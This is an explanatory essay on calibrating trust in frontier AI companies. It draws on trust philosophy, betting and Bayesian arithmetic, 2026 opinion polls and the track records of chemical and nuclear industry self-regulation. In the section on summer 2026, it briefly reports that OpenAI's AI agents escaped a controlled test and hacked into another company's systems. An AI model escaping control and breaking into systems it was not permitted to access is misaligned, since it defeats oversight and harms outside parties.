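# How Much to Trust AI Companies and the People Who Run Them

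## What it means to trust a company with a dangerous technology

A few companies, known in the field as frontier developers, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build rival systems. A model that drafts emails and writes software may also help someone attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, and some researchers fear that more capable successors will act against the wishes of the people who run them. How well the companies handle these dangers matters to many people who have no say in it.

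AI companies handle their technology mostly out of public view. Outsiders can use the products, read what a developer publishes about its tests, and follow lawsuits and leaks. They usually cannot see unpublished tests, warnings that staff raised before a release, what a new model does inside the company before its public release (known as internal deployment), or how leaders weigh a safety measure against a launch date. Any outside judgement about these companies is therefore partly a guess about conduct that outsiders will never observe.

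Waiting for proof would not free outsiders from having to trust a company, if the philosopher Onora O'Neill is right. In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, she argued that every measure for making people keep their word, however elaborate, ultimately depends on somebody's word, so "trust is needed precisely because all guarantees are incomplete."

### Relying on someone and trusting them

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trust from mere reliance. Suppose someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves. Customers with nowhere else to go will keep buying there, and they may rely on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits to make him take precautions. Trusting him, in Baier's sense, means counting on his goodwill and expecting that he wants his customers unharmed. Only people who trust someone can be betrayed by him. Kant's neighbours, who used his regular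 habits as a clock, would have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down.

Baier allowed that trust and reliance are often mixed, but added that a shopkeeper's care for his customers may last only as long as it does not cut into his profits. An AI developer whose chatbot gives bad answers loses subscribers, so its users can rely on the profit motive without knowing whether its leaders care about them. That motive protects people much less when the harm is slow to appear, hard to trace, or falls on someone who was never a customer.

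Trust also requires leaving some discretion to the other party, since nobody can write down in advance everything a surgeon or a plumber ought to do. That discretion lets someone who has been negligent, or worse, present the result as an honest mistake and keep the trust. Baier described the special danger of trusting as vulnerability "to not yet noticed harm, or to disguised ill will." The less a person can see, the longer such a disguise lasts. She also proposed testing whether trust would survive if each side knew what the other was relying on to keep it going, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* explains. A developer fails this test if it keeps the public's trust only because the public has not heard about an accident.

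This kind of trust is always about something specific. Baier wrote of A trusting B with some valued thing C, and the political scientist Russell Hardin of A trusting B to do X. People can't answer "Do you trust Google?" until they know what they would be trusting Google to do, such as give a correct dosage, keep a conversation private, or halt a project that frightens its own engineers. In Baier's example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting it. Even if the babysitter means well, this is untrustworthy, because the parents trusted the babysitter only with the child's care.

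On Hardin's account, which the Stanford entry summarises, people are trustworthy when they value a relationship enough that looking after the other side's interests becomes part of looking after their own. He called this encapsulated interest. The account suits commerce because it doesn't require goodwill, but it has a gap. The entry gives the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff decently because he wants to keep them near for his sexual daydreams. He serves most of their interests but ignores one without their knowing. Wanting to keep a relationship only gives someone a reason to protect the interests whose neglect the other side could notice and leave over. An AI developer therefore has this reason to look after paying customers, on matters they can see. The reason doesn't extend to a person who has never used a chatbot but would be among the victims of an epidemic that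 a chatbot helped to start, because that person has no relationship to break off.

The philosopher Katherine Hawley defined trust without reference to motive. On her view, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it. This definition is useful for judging companies because outsiders can look up explicit commitments and check some of them, but they can't look up motives. However, outsiders can learn little from a record of kept commitments about what a company will do where it has promised nothing, or where keeping a promise has become far more expensive. In those cases, it helps to know why the company kept its earlier commitments.

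It makes sense to talk of trusting a company, because companies make decisions and either keep their commitments or don't. Baier counted firms and nations among the parties that people trust. Some people think this is a mistake, since a company's executives, directors, staff and investors pull in different directions. They are partly right, because even if everyone in a company is honest, it may break its word when the person who gave it has left or lost a vote.

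Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a fact about the other party, and one often exists without the other. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and O'Neill used their example in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, a talk at the Houses of Parliament, to argue that more trust is a foolish aim. "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim," she said. This is usually called calibrated trust, meaning trust whose strength matches how often, and on which matters, the other party proves reliable. Refusing to trust a reliable company is also a calibration error. Placing trust well requires evidence of "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters," as O'Neill is quoted in REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work for Britain's assessment of university research.

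### Competence, honesty and goodwill

Management researchers had arrived at a similar list. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) reviewed 23 earlier accounts of what makes people trust someone and reduced the factors to ability, benevolence and integrity. They noted that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has nearly the same three.

Ability is whether the trusted party can do the job. Benevolence is whether it wants to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit. Integrity, for Mayer and colleagues, means holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. This is broader than honesty, since a firm that openly sought profit at any cost would be honest but would still lack integrity in most people's eyes. For an outsider who cannot look inside the company, the most relevant part of integrity is whether the company tells the truth about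 what it does.

A company can lack any one of these qualities while having the other two. A developer may truthfully report that it found no dangerous abilities in a model, but only because it lacked the competence to design a test that would detect them. A developer that finds such abilities and leaves them out of its published account is dishonest. Another may find the danger, publish it, and release the model anyway because the harm will fall on other people. The three releases may look much alike to outsiders for months, but they call for different responses. Better testing, for example, does nothing about a company that hides its results.

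A developer's leaders may be honest and kind but sincerely believe the danger is smaller than it is. They will then run the same risk as leaders who don't care. This is a failure of judgement, which belongs under competence, though it is easy to misclassify. Evidence that they mean well doesn't show that they judge the danger correctly.

Mayer and colleagues built their 1995 model for one individual trusting another inside an organisation, so it only partly fits AI companies. Their example of benevolence is a mentor's attachment to a protégé, and no company has that attachment to hundreds of millions of strangers. They also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because people can learn about it from third parties, while evidence of benevolence builds up slowly through direct dealings. If that is right, most of the public stays at the early stage with an AI developer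 and has far more evidence about its honesty than about its goodwill.

### How sure is sure enough

A person also has to decide how confident they need to be before depending on someone. The sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, treated the decision to depend on someone as a bet. In his main example, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, on a Friday afternoon because he needed £200,000 within half an hour to get a ship out of an Amsterdam yard. The manager arranged it in minutes, with no contract or paperwork. Hambros risked losing the £200,000 and stood to gain the shipowner's future business.

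Let p be the probability that the other party proves reliable, G the gain if it does, and L the loss if it does not, both measured against not depending on it at all. The average result of depending on it is then

pG − (1 − p)L

which is above zero when pG is greater than (1 − p)L. Collecting the terms in p gives p(L + G) > L, and so depending on the party pays when

p > L / (L + G).

Coleman wrote the same rule in terms of odds, as p/(1 − p) > L/G. If the shipowner's future business was worth, say, £10,000 to Hambros, the manager had to be more than 200/210, or about 95%, sure of him.

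When someone asks a chatbot how to fix a spreadsheet, a right answer saves ten minutes and a wrong one wastes ten. The loss L equals the gain G, so the chatbot is worth using if it is right more than 50% of the time. If a decision could instead lead to a catastrophe 999 times as large as the gain, the threshold rises to 999/1,000, or 99.9%. A party that is reliable 95% of the time is an excellent source of spreadsheet advice, but trusting it with the catastrophic decision gives an average result of 0.95G − 0.05 × 999G, which is a loss of 49 times the gain.

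So the same degree of reliability can be ample for one purpose and far too little for another. A good record on small matters is also little evidence of p on large ones. Mayer and colleagues noted that people trust within a domain, and that a manager may trust an analyst with the numbers but still keep that analyst away from an important customer. Temptation also changes with the task. In *On the Reliability of Trusting* (2001), the economist Harvey James modelled agents who differ in how much they mind breaking a promise, and showed that a trusted agent is less likely to keep a promise as the promised work gets harder. A developer gets paid for writing good answers, so its record of doing that is little evidence of whether it would hold back a finished product while a competitor ships.

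To rule out a failure rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, an observer needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. A chatbot's users can generate that many spreadsheet answers in minutes, but there is no way to get 3,000 decisions about whether to release a catastrophic technology.

James pointed out two of the rule's weaknesses. It doesn't explain where p comes from, and it assumes that the only alternative to trusting is walking away, when in practice people can monitor, insure, sue or regulate. The second is easy to fix. If monitoring or some other arrangement would yield a gain of M, the expected gain from trusting has to exceed M instead of zero, and the threshold rises to (L + M)/(L + G). With L and G both at 10 and M at 4, it goes from 50% to 70%. In James's model, an agent is also more likely to do the work when the employer monitors them than when the employer simply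 trusts them.

The rule leaves out feelings that affect how people behave. It assumes no aversion to risk. In *Trust, Risk and Betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2003) also found in experiments that people demand better odds before depending on a stranger's choice than before taking an otherwise identical gamble decided by chance. People seem to dislike betrayal itself, apart from losing the money. Someone who wants a probability higher than L/(L + G) before trusting a company may be taking that dislike into account, and isn't obviously wrong to.

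Most people affected by frontier AI can't avoid depending on its developers, who build the systems whether or not any particular person approves. These people can still choose how closely to watch the developers and what rules to ask for. The threshold for trust then helps them judge when they can safely stop watching.

### Changing the estimate

Where does p come from? Hardin's answer, as the Stanford entry quotes him, was that a person makes a rough estimate and then corrects it as new evidence arrives. Bayes' rule says by how much, and it is simplest in odds. A probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The rule is

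new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose someone is 80% confident that a developer runs every safety test it has promised to run. Then a former employee reports that managers skipped one. Such a report might turn up 5% of the time if the developer keeps its promise (people misremember, or hold grudges) and 50% of the time if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, so the odds fall from 4 to 1 to 0.4 to 1, a probability of about 29%. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change the person's confidence, even if it sounds impressive.

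Coleman's odds form makes it easy to combine the two calculations. The spreadsheet answer requires odds of better than 1 to 1, and the catastrophic decision requires better than 999 to 1. Someone who starts at 4 to 1 would need evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 250 to reach the second threshold. Eight independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely to come from a reliable company as from an unreliable one, would be just enough, because eight twos multiplied together make 256. Eight reassuring statements from the same press office would count as closer to one piece of evidence, because they aren't independent.

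The arithmetic is easier than doing it honestly. Several philosophers in the Stanford entry observe that trusting someone makes people resist evidence against them. Distrust may well make people resist evidence in someone's favor. Writing down the two probabilities before a story breaks gives some protection against this.

### Three decisions that share a word

A person who says "I trust Anthropic" or "I don't trust Meta" may be thinking of any of three different decisions, and a pollster who asks about trust may get a mix of answers to all three.

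Using a company's product mostly means trusting the company to be competent at a task. Mistakes tend to be small and often show up quickly, so users can learn from experience how likely the product is to work. People can also use a product while distrusting its maker. What the company does with the things they type in is a separate question of honesty, and users can't judge that from the answers they get.

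Trusting a company's statements means trusting both its honesty and its competence, because a company can sincerely report something false about its own systems. The stakes depend on what the listener does with the statement. A journalist who repeats a claim about a model's speed risks having to publish a correction, while a legislator who drops a safety bill because a company said its own precautions were enough risks a very large loss.

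Wanting a company to become more powerful is a far bigger commitment. People make it when they take a job improving its models, invest in it, or back laws and contracts that favour it. The commitment is hard to reverse, and it covers decisions no one has yet imagined, which future leaders may make. It is more like giving a babysitter the deeds to your house than hiring one for an evening. Outsiders know least about the company's goodwill and judgement, which matter most for this kind of trust.

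People who back one developer often argue that somebody will build the technology, so a careful company should get there before a careless one. If one company is 90% likely to handle a dangerous system well and its rival is 80% likely, the first is the better choice as long as one of the two is certain to have the system, even though both fall far below the 99.9% threshold. The argument also assumes that helping one company does not make all of them go faster, and each developer can make the same argument about the others. If there is another option, such as a law that slows every developer at once, the careful company is no longer being compared only with its careless rival, and both companies again need to meet something like the 99.9% threshold.

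## How much the public trusts AI companies, and how to read the polls

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 74% of US adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had "not so much"), while 21% had some and 3% had a lot. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended ten days earlier, found a similar percentage on a different question: 73% thought AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

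The match is mostly a coincidence. Quinnipiac asked how people feel about some executives, while Reuters/Ipsos asked them to judge precautions, and someone could easily think that a company's leaders are honest but doing too little. In Hardin's formula, A trusts B to do X, but Quinnipiac's question doesn't specify an X. Neither does YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026), a one-question poll of 13 November. A person who answers "none at all" may think that the leaders lie, or that they are sincere but out of their depth.

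### What people doubt about the companies

The polling firm Morning Consult came closer to separating competence, honesty and goodwill. On 6 May 2026 it asked 1,048 US adults to mark the statements they agreed with in a list about US AI companies. About twice as many people credited the companies with competence as with honesty or goodwill. In the poll, 24% agreed that the companies' products help people do their jobs more effectively, and 24% that their technology is impressive. Only 13% agreed that the companies are upfront about limitations and risks, and 13% that they sincerely want to limit the harm their products do (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*).

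The same list shows how much a poll's format matters. People can leave a checklist blank, but a four-point scale pushes them to choose an answer. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60% agreed with neither. This is hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's 74% unless many of the 74% have no particular view of these leaders and pick a low answer because they have no reason to pick a high one.

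Polls show little public faith in AI companies' goodwill. In a Quinnipiac poll from March 2026, only 5% thought that organisations representing their interests are driving AI development, and 47% said that they are not, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults on 13–15 May why AI companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities said that the companies want more power and want to replace workers. Smaller majorities also named medical and scientific progress, so many people evidently attribute both kinds of motive to the companies.

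### Ratings of particular companies and leaders

On 2–4 May 2026, the polling firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline about eight technology companies and their leaders. *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (Veleonis, 2026), a press release from the consultancy that published the survey with co/efficient, reports negative net ratings (the share with a positive view minus the share with a negative one) for all eight leaders. Microsoft's Satya Nadella is at −3, Anthropic's Dario Amodei at −33, OpenAI's Sam Altman at −51 and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg at −66.

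Five months later Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, published much milder figures. Its *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), a survey of 1–5 October, gives Altman a net rating of −9 and Amodei −6, mainly because 65% of respondents were unfamiliar with Altman and 83% with Amodei. If only about 18% of people have a view of Amodei, his net rating cannot fall below −18. The voter survey's −33 only makes sense if voters knew him far better than Navigator's respondents did, or if the calculation left out people with no opinion. Leaving them out of Navigator's figures gives −33 for Amodei, matching the voter survey, and −26 for Altman, still much better than his −51 there. On that reading, the few people who know of Amodei dislike him by two to one.

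Ratings of companies vary just as much. In Morning Consult's tracking for March and April 2026, 17% of adults trusted Anthropic to do the right thing, 9% didn't and 73% had no opinion, for a net score of +8. OpenAI scored +9. In the voter survey, both had net ratings between −20 and −42. Axios reported that the Harris Poll ranked Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th for reputation among 100 highly visible companies. Anthropic's press officers and its critics can therefore each cite a respectable survey to support their view of its public image.

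### Trust in AI, its answers, businesses and the government

Pollsters also ask about AI itself, what it writes, the businesses that use it and the government that is supposed to regulate it. Quinnipiac asked about AI's answers in March, when live interviewers phoned 1,397 randomly selected adults for an earlier poll also titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The interviews for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) ran from 17 to 23 February, and The Next Web (2026) reported what Americans told Pew about companies and government. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a yearly series with Bentley University, covers businesses in general.

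| Object of trust | Question | Answers | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | How much do you trust AI, if at all? | 37% a lot or some, 63% a little or not at all | Laughlin, May |
| What AI writes | How much of the time can you trust information generated by AI? | 21% most or almost all of the time, 76% some of the time or hardly ever | Quinnipiac University Poll, March |
| US companies | How confident are you that they can develop AI responsibly? | 59% little or not at all | Pew, in The Next Web |
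| Businesses | How much do you trust them to use AI responsibly? | 27% a lot or some | Gallup, 2026 |
| AI companies' leaders | How much trust do you have in them? | 24% a lot or some, 74% not so much or none | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| US government | How confident are you that it can regulate AI effectively? | 67% little or not at all | Pew, in The Next Web |

The table shortens some questions. Its rows use different scales, so a ten-point gap between two of them may mean nothing. The 76% who doubt AI's answers include 49% who said they can trust them "only some of the time". That is a fair description of how often chatbots are right, and it hardly counts as distrust.

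Comparisons within a single survey are safer because the respondents, dates and method are the same. In Pew's survey, more people lacked confidence in the government (67%) than in the companies (59%). When Morning Consult asked which institutions people trust to use AI responsibly, AI companies scored −14, ahead of large technology companies at −18 and the federal government at −28. Only respondents themselves (+16), their friends and their families had positive scores. In Morning Consult's brand tracking, ChatGPT scores +18 in the United States, twice the score of its maker, OpenAI, partly because more people know the product.

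Americans nevertheless want the government to act. In the voter survey, 58% favoured more federal regulation of AI, though 83% distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it. The word "independent" may have appealed to people who trust neither the companies nor the politicians.

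### Using what one doesn't trust

Americans have taken up AI quickly without trusting it more. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share who told Quinnipiac they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51%, while trust in its answers barely moved. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that use of at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, but confidence in AI to act in the public interest stayed at 46%.

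This is mostly what the betting rule from the previous section predicts, though pollsters tend to call it a paradox. People can sensibly look things up with a chatbot they only half trust and still refuse to let it decide anything important. In the Rutgers survey, fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions on matters such as loans or parole without human supervision. Some people also have no choice, as 31% of employed adults said their job requires them to use AI. Katherine Ognyanova, a coauthor of the Rutgers report, similarly said that people adopt AI because it is "useful, convenient or expected of us."

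That explanation assumes that people check the answers when it matters, but some don't. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), a Morning Consult poll of 27–30 May, reports that more than a quarter of respondents had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. About as many had used AI for medical information. The survey doesn't establish how many had acted on medical information from AI without checking it.

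AI use may not be rising everywhere either. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed about 1,300 adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July, and 1,241 people took part both times. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. The rise was largest among people aged 65 and over (25% to 34%), so school holidays don't explain it. A four-month dip in one panel doesn't outweigh a two-year rise in several other surveys, but it is a reason to be careful about describing AI use as "surging".

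### Other countries

Americans are unusually distrustful of their government's ability to regulate AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from March and April 2025. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country, just below Japan's 32%. The average was 54%, and the highest was Singapore's 81%. That same spring, Pew asked whether people trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, and 44% of Americans did. The two American results differ by thirteen points with a change of wording and pollster, so small differences in the country rankings mean little, though the fifty-point gap between Singapore and the United States is surely real.

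Those surveys are about governments. The widest comparison for a company's product is Morning Consult's tracking of ChatGPT in 28 countries, up to April 2026. Net trust runs from 80.4 in Nigeria and 72.5 in India down to 18.0 in the United States and 3.0 in Canada. Over the previous year it rose by 11 points in Indonesia and 9.9 in India, and fell in Australia, Canada and the United States.

Most of the 77-point gap between Nigerians and Canadians must come from differences between the respondents, not from how OpenAI treats them: what they use ChatGPT for, what they have read about it, how readily they give positive answers to pollsters, and who is in the sample. Stanford HAI notes that in another international survey, which the University of Melbourne ran online with KPMG, the Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and well educated. Some of the gap could also be reasonable.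 A free source of medical or legal advice is worth more to someone with no affordable alternative, so that person needs less confidence in it before relying on it. But Morning Consult asked whether people trust ChatGPT to "do the right thing", and the answer to that shouldn't depend on their access to a doctor.

### Democrats and Republicans

American opinion has also shifted quickly along party lines. In late 2024, the Rutgers researchers found that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The shifts cancelled out, so the overall figure hardly moved. According to Axios, OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Anthropic's gap is only one point. Earlier in 2026, the company had angered the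 Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The surveys don't agree on everything. Gallup also found that Republicans were the most willing to trust businesses' use of AI, but their trust fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop of any political group. But Gallup asked about businesses, while Rutgers asked about AI.

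The most likely cause of the reversal is the change of president in January 2025 and Donald Trump's support for the industry since then. If so, many people are judging the companies by their political allies. Where people can judge from their own experience, the parties hardly differ. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 19% of Republicans, 20% of Democrats and 21% of independents said they can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time. Majorities of both parties also want strict regulation, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans telling the Rutgers researchers so.

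The gap between the parties on the pace of AI development may have widened during 2026. At the end of May, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said in an AP-NORC poll that it was developing too fast, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The two pollsters asked different questions, so the change is suggestive at most. In another October poll, for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 63% of Democrats but 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

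### Did the summer of 2026 change opinion?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher publicly left Anthropic over fears for humanity's survival, and major AI companies called for a slowdown. Readers might expect public trust in these companies to have fallen sharply.

The polls contain little sign of that. The closest to a clean comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The share answering "more harm" was 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September 2026, so the 11-point rise came before the incidents and the share did not rise after them. Morning Consult also found attitudes worsening before the summer, with the share of adults who do not trust AI at all rising from 27% in August 2025 to 36%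 in May 2026. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society did rise, from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question began in March. With samples of this size, though, chance alone can produce a difference of almost four points between two polls.

On the speed of AI development, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said "too quickly" in February, and AP-NORC found that 64% said "too fast" in October. But 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, the share would have fallen from 75% to about 65%. The two polls can therefore suggest either no change or a decline, depending on whether unsure respondents are counted, so they are not good evidence that Americans relaxed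 about AI over the summer. Results from a single pollster also vary. YouGov found that 71% of Americans said "too fast" on 9–11 May. Three weeks later, on a similar question, the national figure must have been lower, because Democrats had the highest share of any party group at 71%.

Navigator's figures swing the most. In September, 42% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably, and by early October it was 46% to 45%. Among Republicans, net favourability was +17 in December 2025, −1 in September and +15 in October. The September dip could be a real scare that faded within weeks, possibly with help from Trump's meeting that month with technology leaders, who signed a pledge there to police themselves. But subgroups contain few respondents, and one odd sample in September would produce the same pattern.

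Annenberg's panel has the best design for this question because it interviews mostly the same people each time, so a change in the results is unlikely to come from reaching different people. Between its two rounds, opposition to new data centres nearby rose by 11.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.9 to 16.6). The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country changed by −2.4 points (−7.2 to +2.4), which is indistinguishable from no change. People's views on a nearby data centre can therefore change within four months while their general view of AI stays about the same. The second round ended on 19 July, shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, so it can serve only as a baseline for measuring any effect of that disclosure.

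Quinnipiac's September release gives no earlier figure to compare with the 74% for the leaders, so that number may have been the same in the spring.

Even a clear drop after July would not have shown that the incidents caused it, because the calls for a slowdown, the White House meeting and a midterm campaign in which data centres were an issue all happened in the same weeks. To isolate the effect of an incident, researchers would need to ask the same people just before and just after it, or tell a random half of a sample about it and compare the answers, and none of these surveys did either.

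### Whether the distrust is deserved

Polls can't settle whether the companies are trustworthy, because respondents see no more of what happens inside them than other outsiders do. Many don't know much about the technology either. When the Rutgers researchers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%, about what coin flips would give. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understand the basics.

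Some distrust is plainly miscalibrated. In March, Quinnipiac asked people whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if AI were proven more accurate than a human. Most wanted both, which is sensible if the two make different mistakes. But 14% wanted only the human, who in this scenario would be wrong more often. They may have reasons other than accuracy, such as wanting somebody to hold responsible.

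Low trust in AI companies' leaders as a group is easier to defend. Someone who knows nothing about Altman or Amodei can still have a view on how executives behave when a lot of money is at stake, and may be right. But a single estimate for the whole group is a poor guide to any one member. Suppose that one company keeps 95% of its safety promises and four others keep 40%. Someone who expects each company to keep half its promises is close to the true average of 51%, but underrates the careful company by 45 points and overrates each of the others by 10. Distrusting all the companies equally also gives none of them a reason to improve.

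The public trusts some AI companies more than others, but the differences seem to have little to do with AI safety. In the voter survey, Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had positive ratings, by 20 points on average, while Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had negative ones. People have known the first four for decades through shopping, phones, search and office software. When asked which of the eight companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly, 59% of voters chose none or were unsure, and only 10% chose Google, the top company. The poll doesn't show whether those 59% had looked into the companies' conduct and found it inadequate or had never looked into it.

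## Taking a starting estimate from earlier industries

In the earlier example, a report of a skipped safety test cut someone's confidence in a developer from 80% to about 29%. The 80% was arbitrary. If the same person had started at 30%, the same report would have cut their confidence to about 4%. Most people start from an impression, perhaps from an interview with a likeable founder or a bad week of headlines. It is safer to start from a base rate, which is how often the thing in question happened in a comparable group, and to use it until there is evidence about the particular case.

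AI developers are too new to have their own base rate for catastrophes. Companies in older industries, including chemical makers, reactor operators, Boeing and the cigarette companies, have handled something dangerous, known more about it than any outsider and asked the public to rely on them. People remember some of these cases because they went wrong, so a simple count would make companies look worse than they are. This problem is smallest for chemical makers, because researchers could compare members of a safety scheme with more than a thousand firms outside it, most of which never made the news.

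### Chemical makers after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that favourable opinion of US chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In 1989 the industry's US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a code of conduct that every member had to accept.

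The code covered over 100 management practices but set no targets. For example, it called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases," and King and Lenox pointed out that a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist," and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

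King and Lenox tested the code using a federal database in which factories must report their toxic emissions. They covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996 and weighted each chemical by how poisonous it is. They scored each facility by how far its emissions were above or below their estimate of what was normal for its size and sub-industry, which let them compare a small paint factory with other small paint factories.

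Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members. In the simpler of two analyses, members also improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, though that method estimates the effect of membership only from the few firms that joined or left during the period. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years, so anyone who looked only at the members would have thought the code was working.

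This comparison is hard to interpret because firms choose whether to join. If the firms that joined had the hardest clean-up problems, they might lag even if the code was helping them. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. Suppose a company signs the code because of pressure over its plant in New Jersey. Its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, though nothing has changed there. Comparing such plants with similar plants outside the scheme is a fairer test.

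Across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase offset about four years of progress. The size of the effect is uncertain. In an earlier draft, with fewer plants, they found no reduction on average and a rise of 7–9% in some versions of the analysis. The method also assumes that companies don't carry cleaner techniques from one plant to another. If they do, the estimated increase is probably too low.

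The same economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they estimated that members had 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, a drop of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a drop of only 0.66 per 100 plants, which would still avoid an estimated $180 million in losses a year. A likely reason that members did better on accidents than on toxic releases is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its own staff and makes the evening news, while toxic releases drift over the neighbours and appear in a federal database that few people read.

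The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005, but this doesn't seem to have helped. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no discernible effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Perhaps certifiers can't do much when the code sets no limit on pollution.

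Responsible Care is weak evidence about the competence of chemical companies, which plainly knew how to cut emissions. It is better evidence about their goodwill towards people who can't see what they are breathing. Dirty firms were more likely to sign, so learning that a company had signed should have made someone slightly less confident that it was clean compared with similar companies (a likelihood ratio below 1).

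### Reactor operators in the United States and Japan

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That December, US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect each other's plants. The US commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill studied INPO closely to see whether oil drillers could copy it, and published its account in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter of its final report.

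INPO visits each site every two years with a team of about 20, many of them on loan from other operators. The team spends two weeks preparing, two weeks at the plant and up to two more on the report. Once a year INPO's president gathers the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room and reads out a grade for every site, from 1 (best) to 5. A chief executive whose site got a 4 must explain it at the meeting. A 5 means a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. The operators' jointly owned insurer also charges less for sites with better grades.

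Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, showed how far INPO would go. From late 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job, and the owner's answers didn't satisfy them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several of the owner's top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

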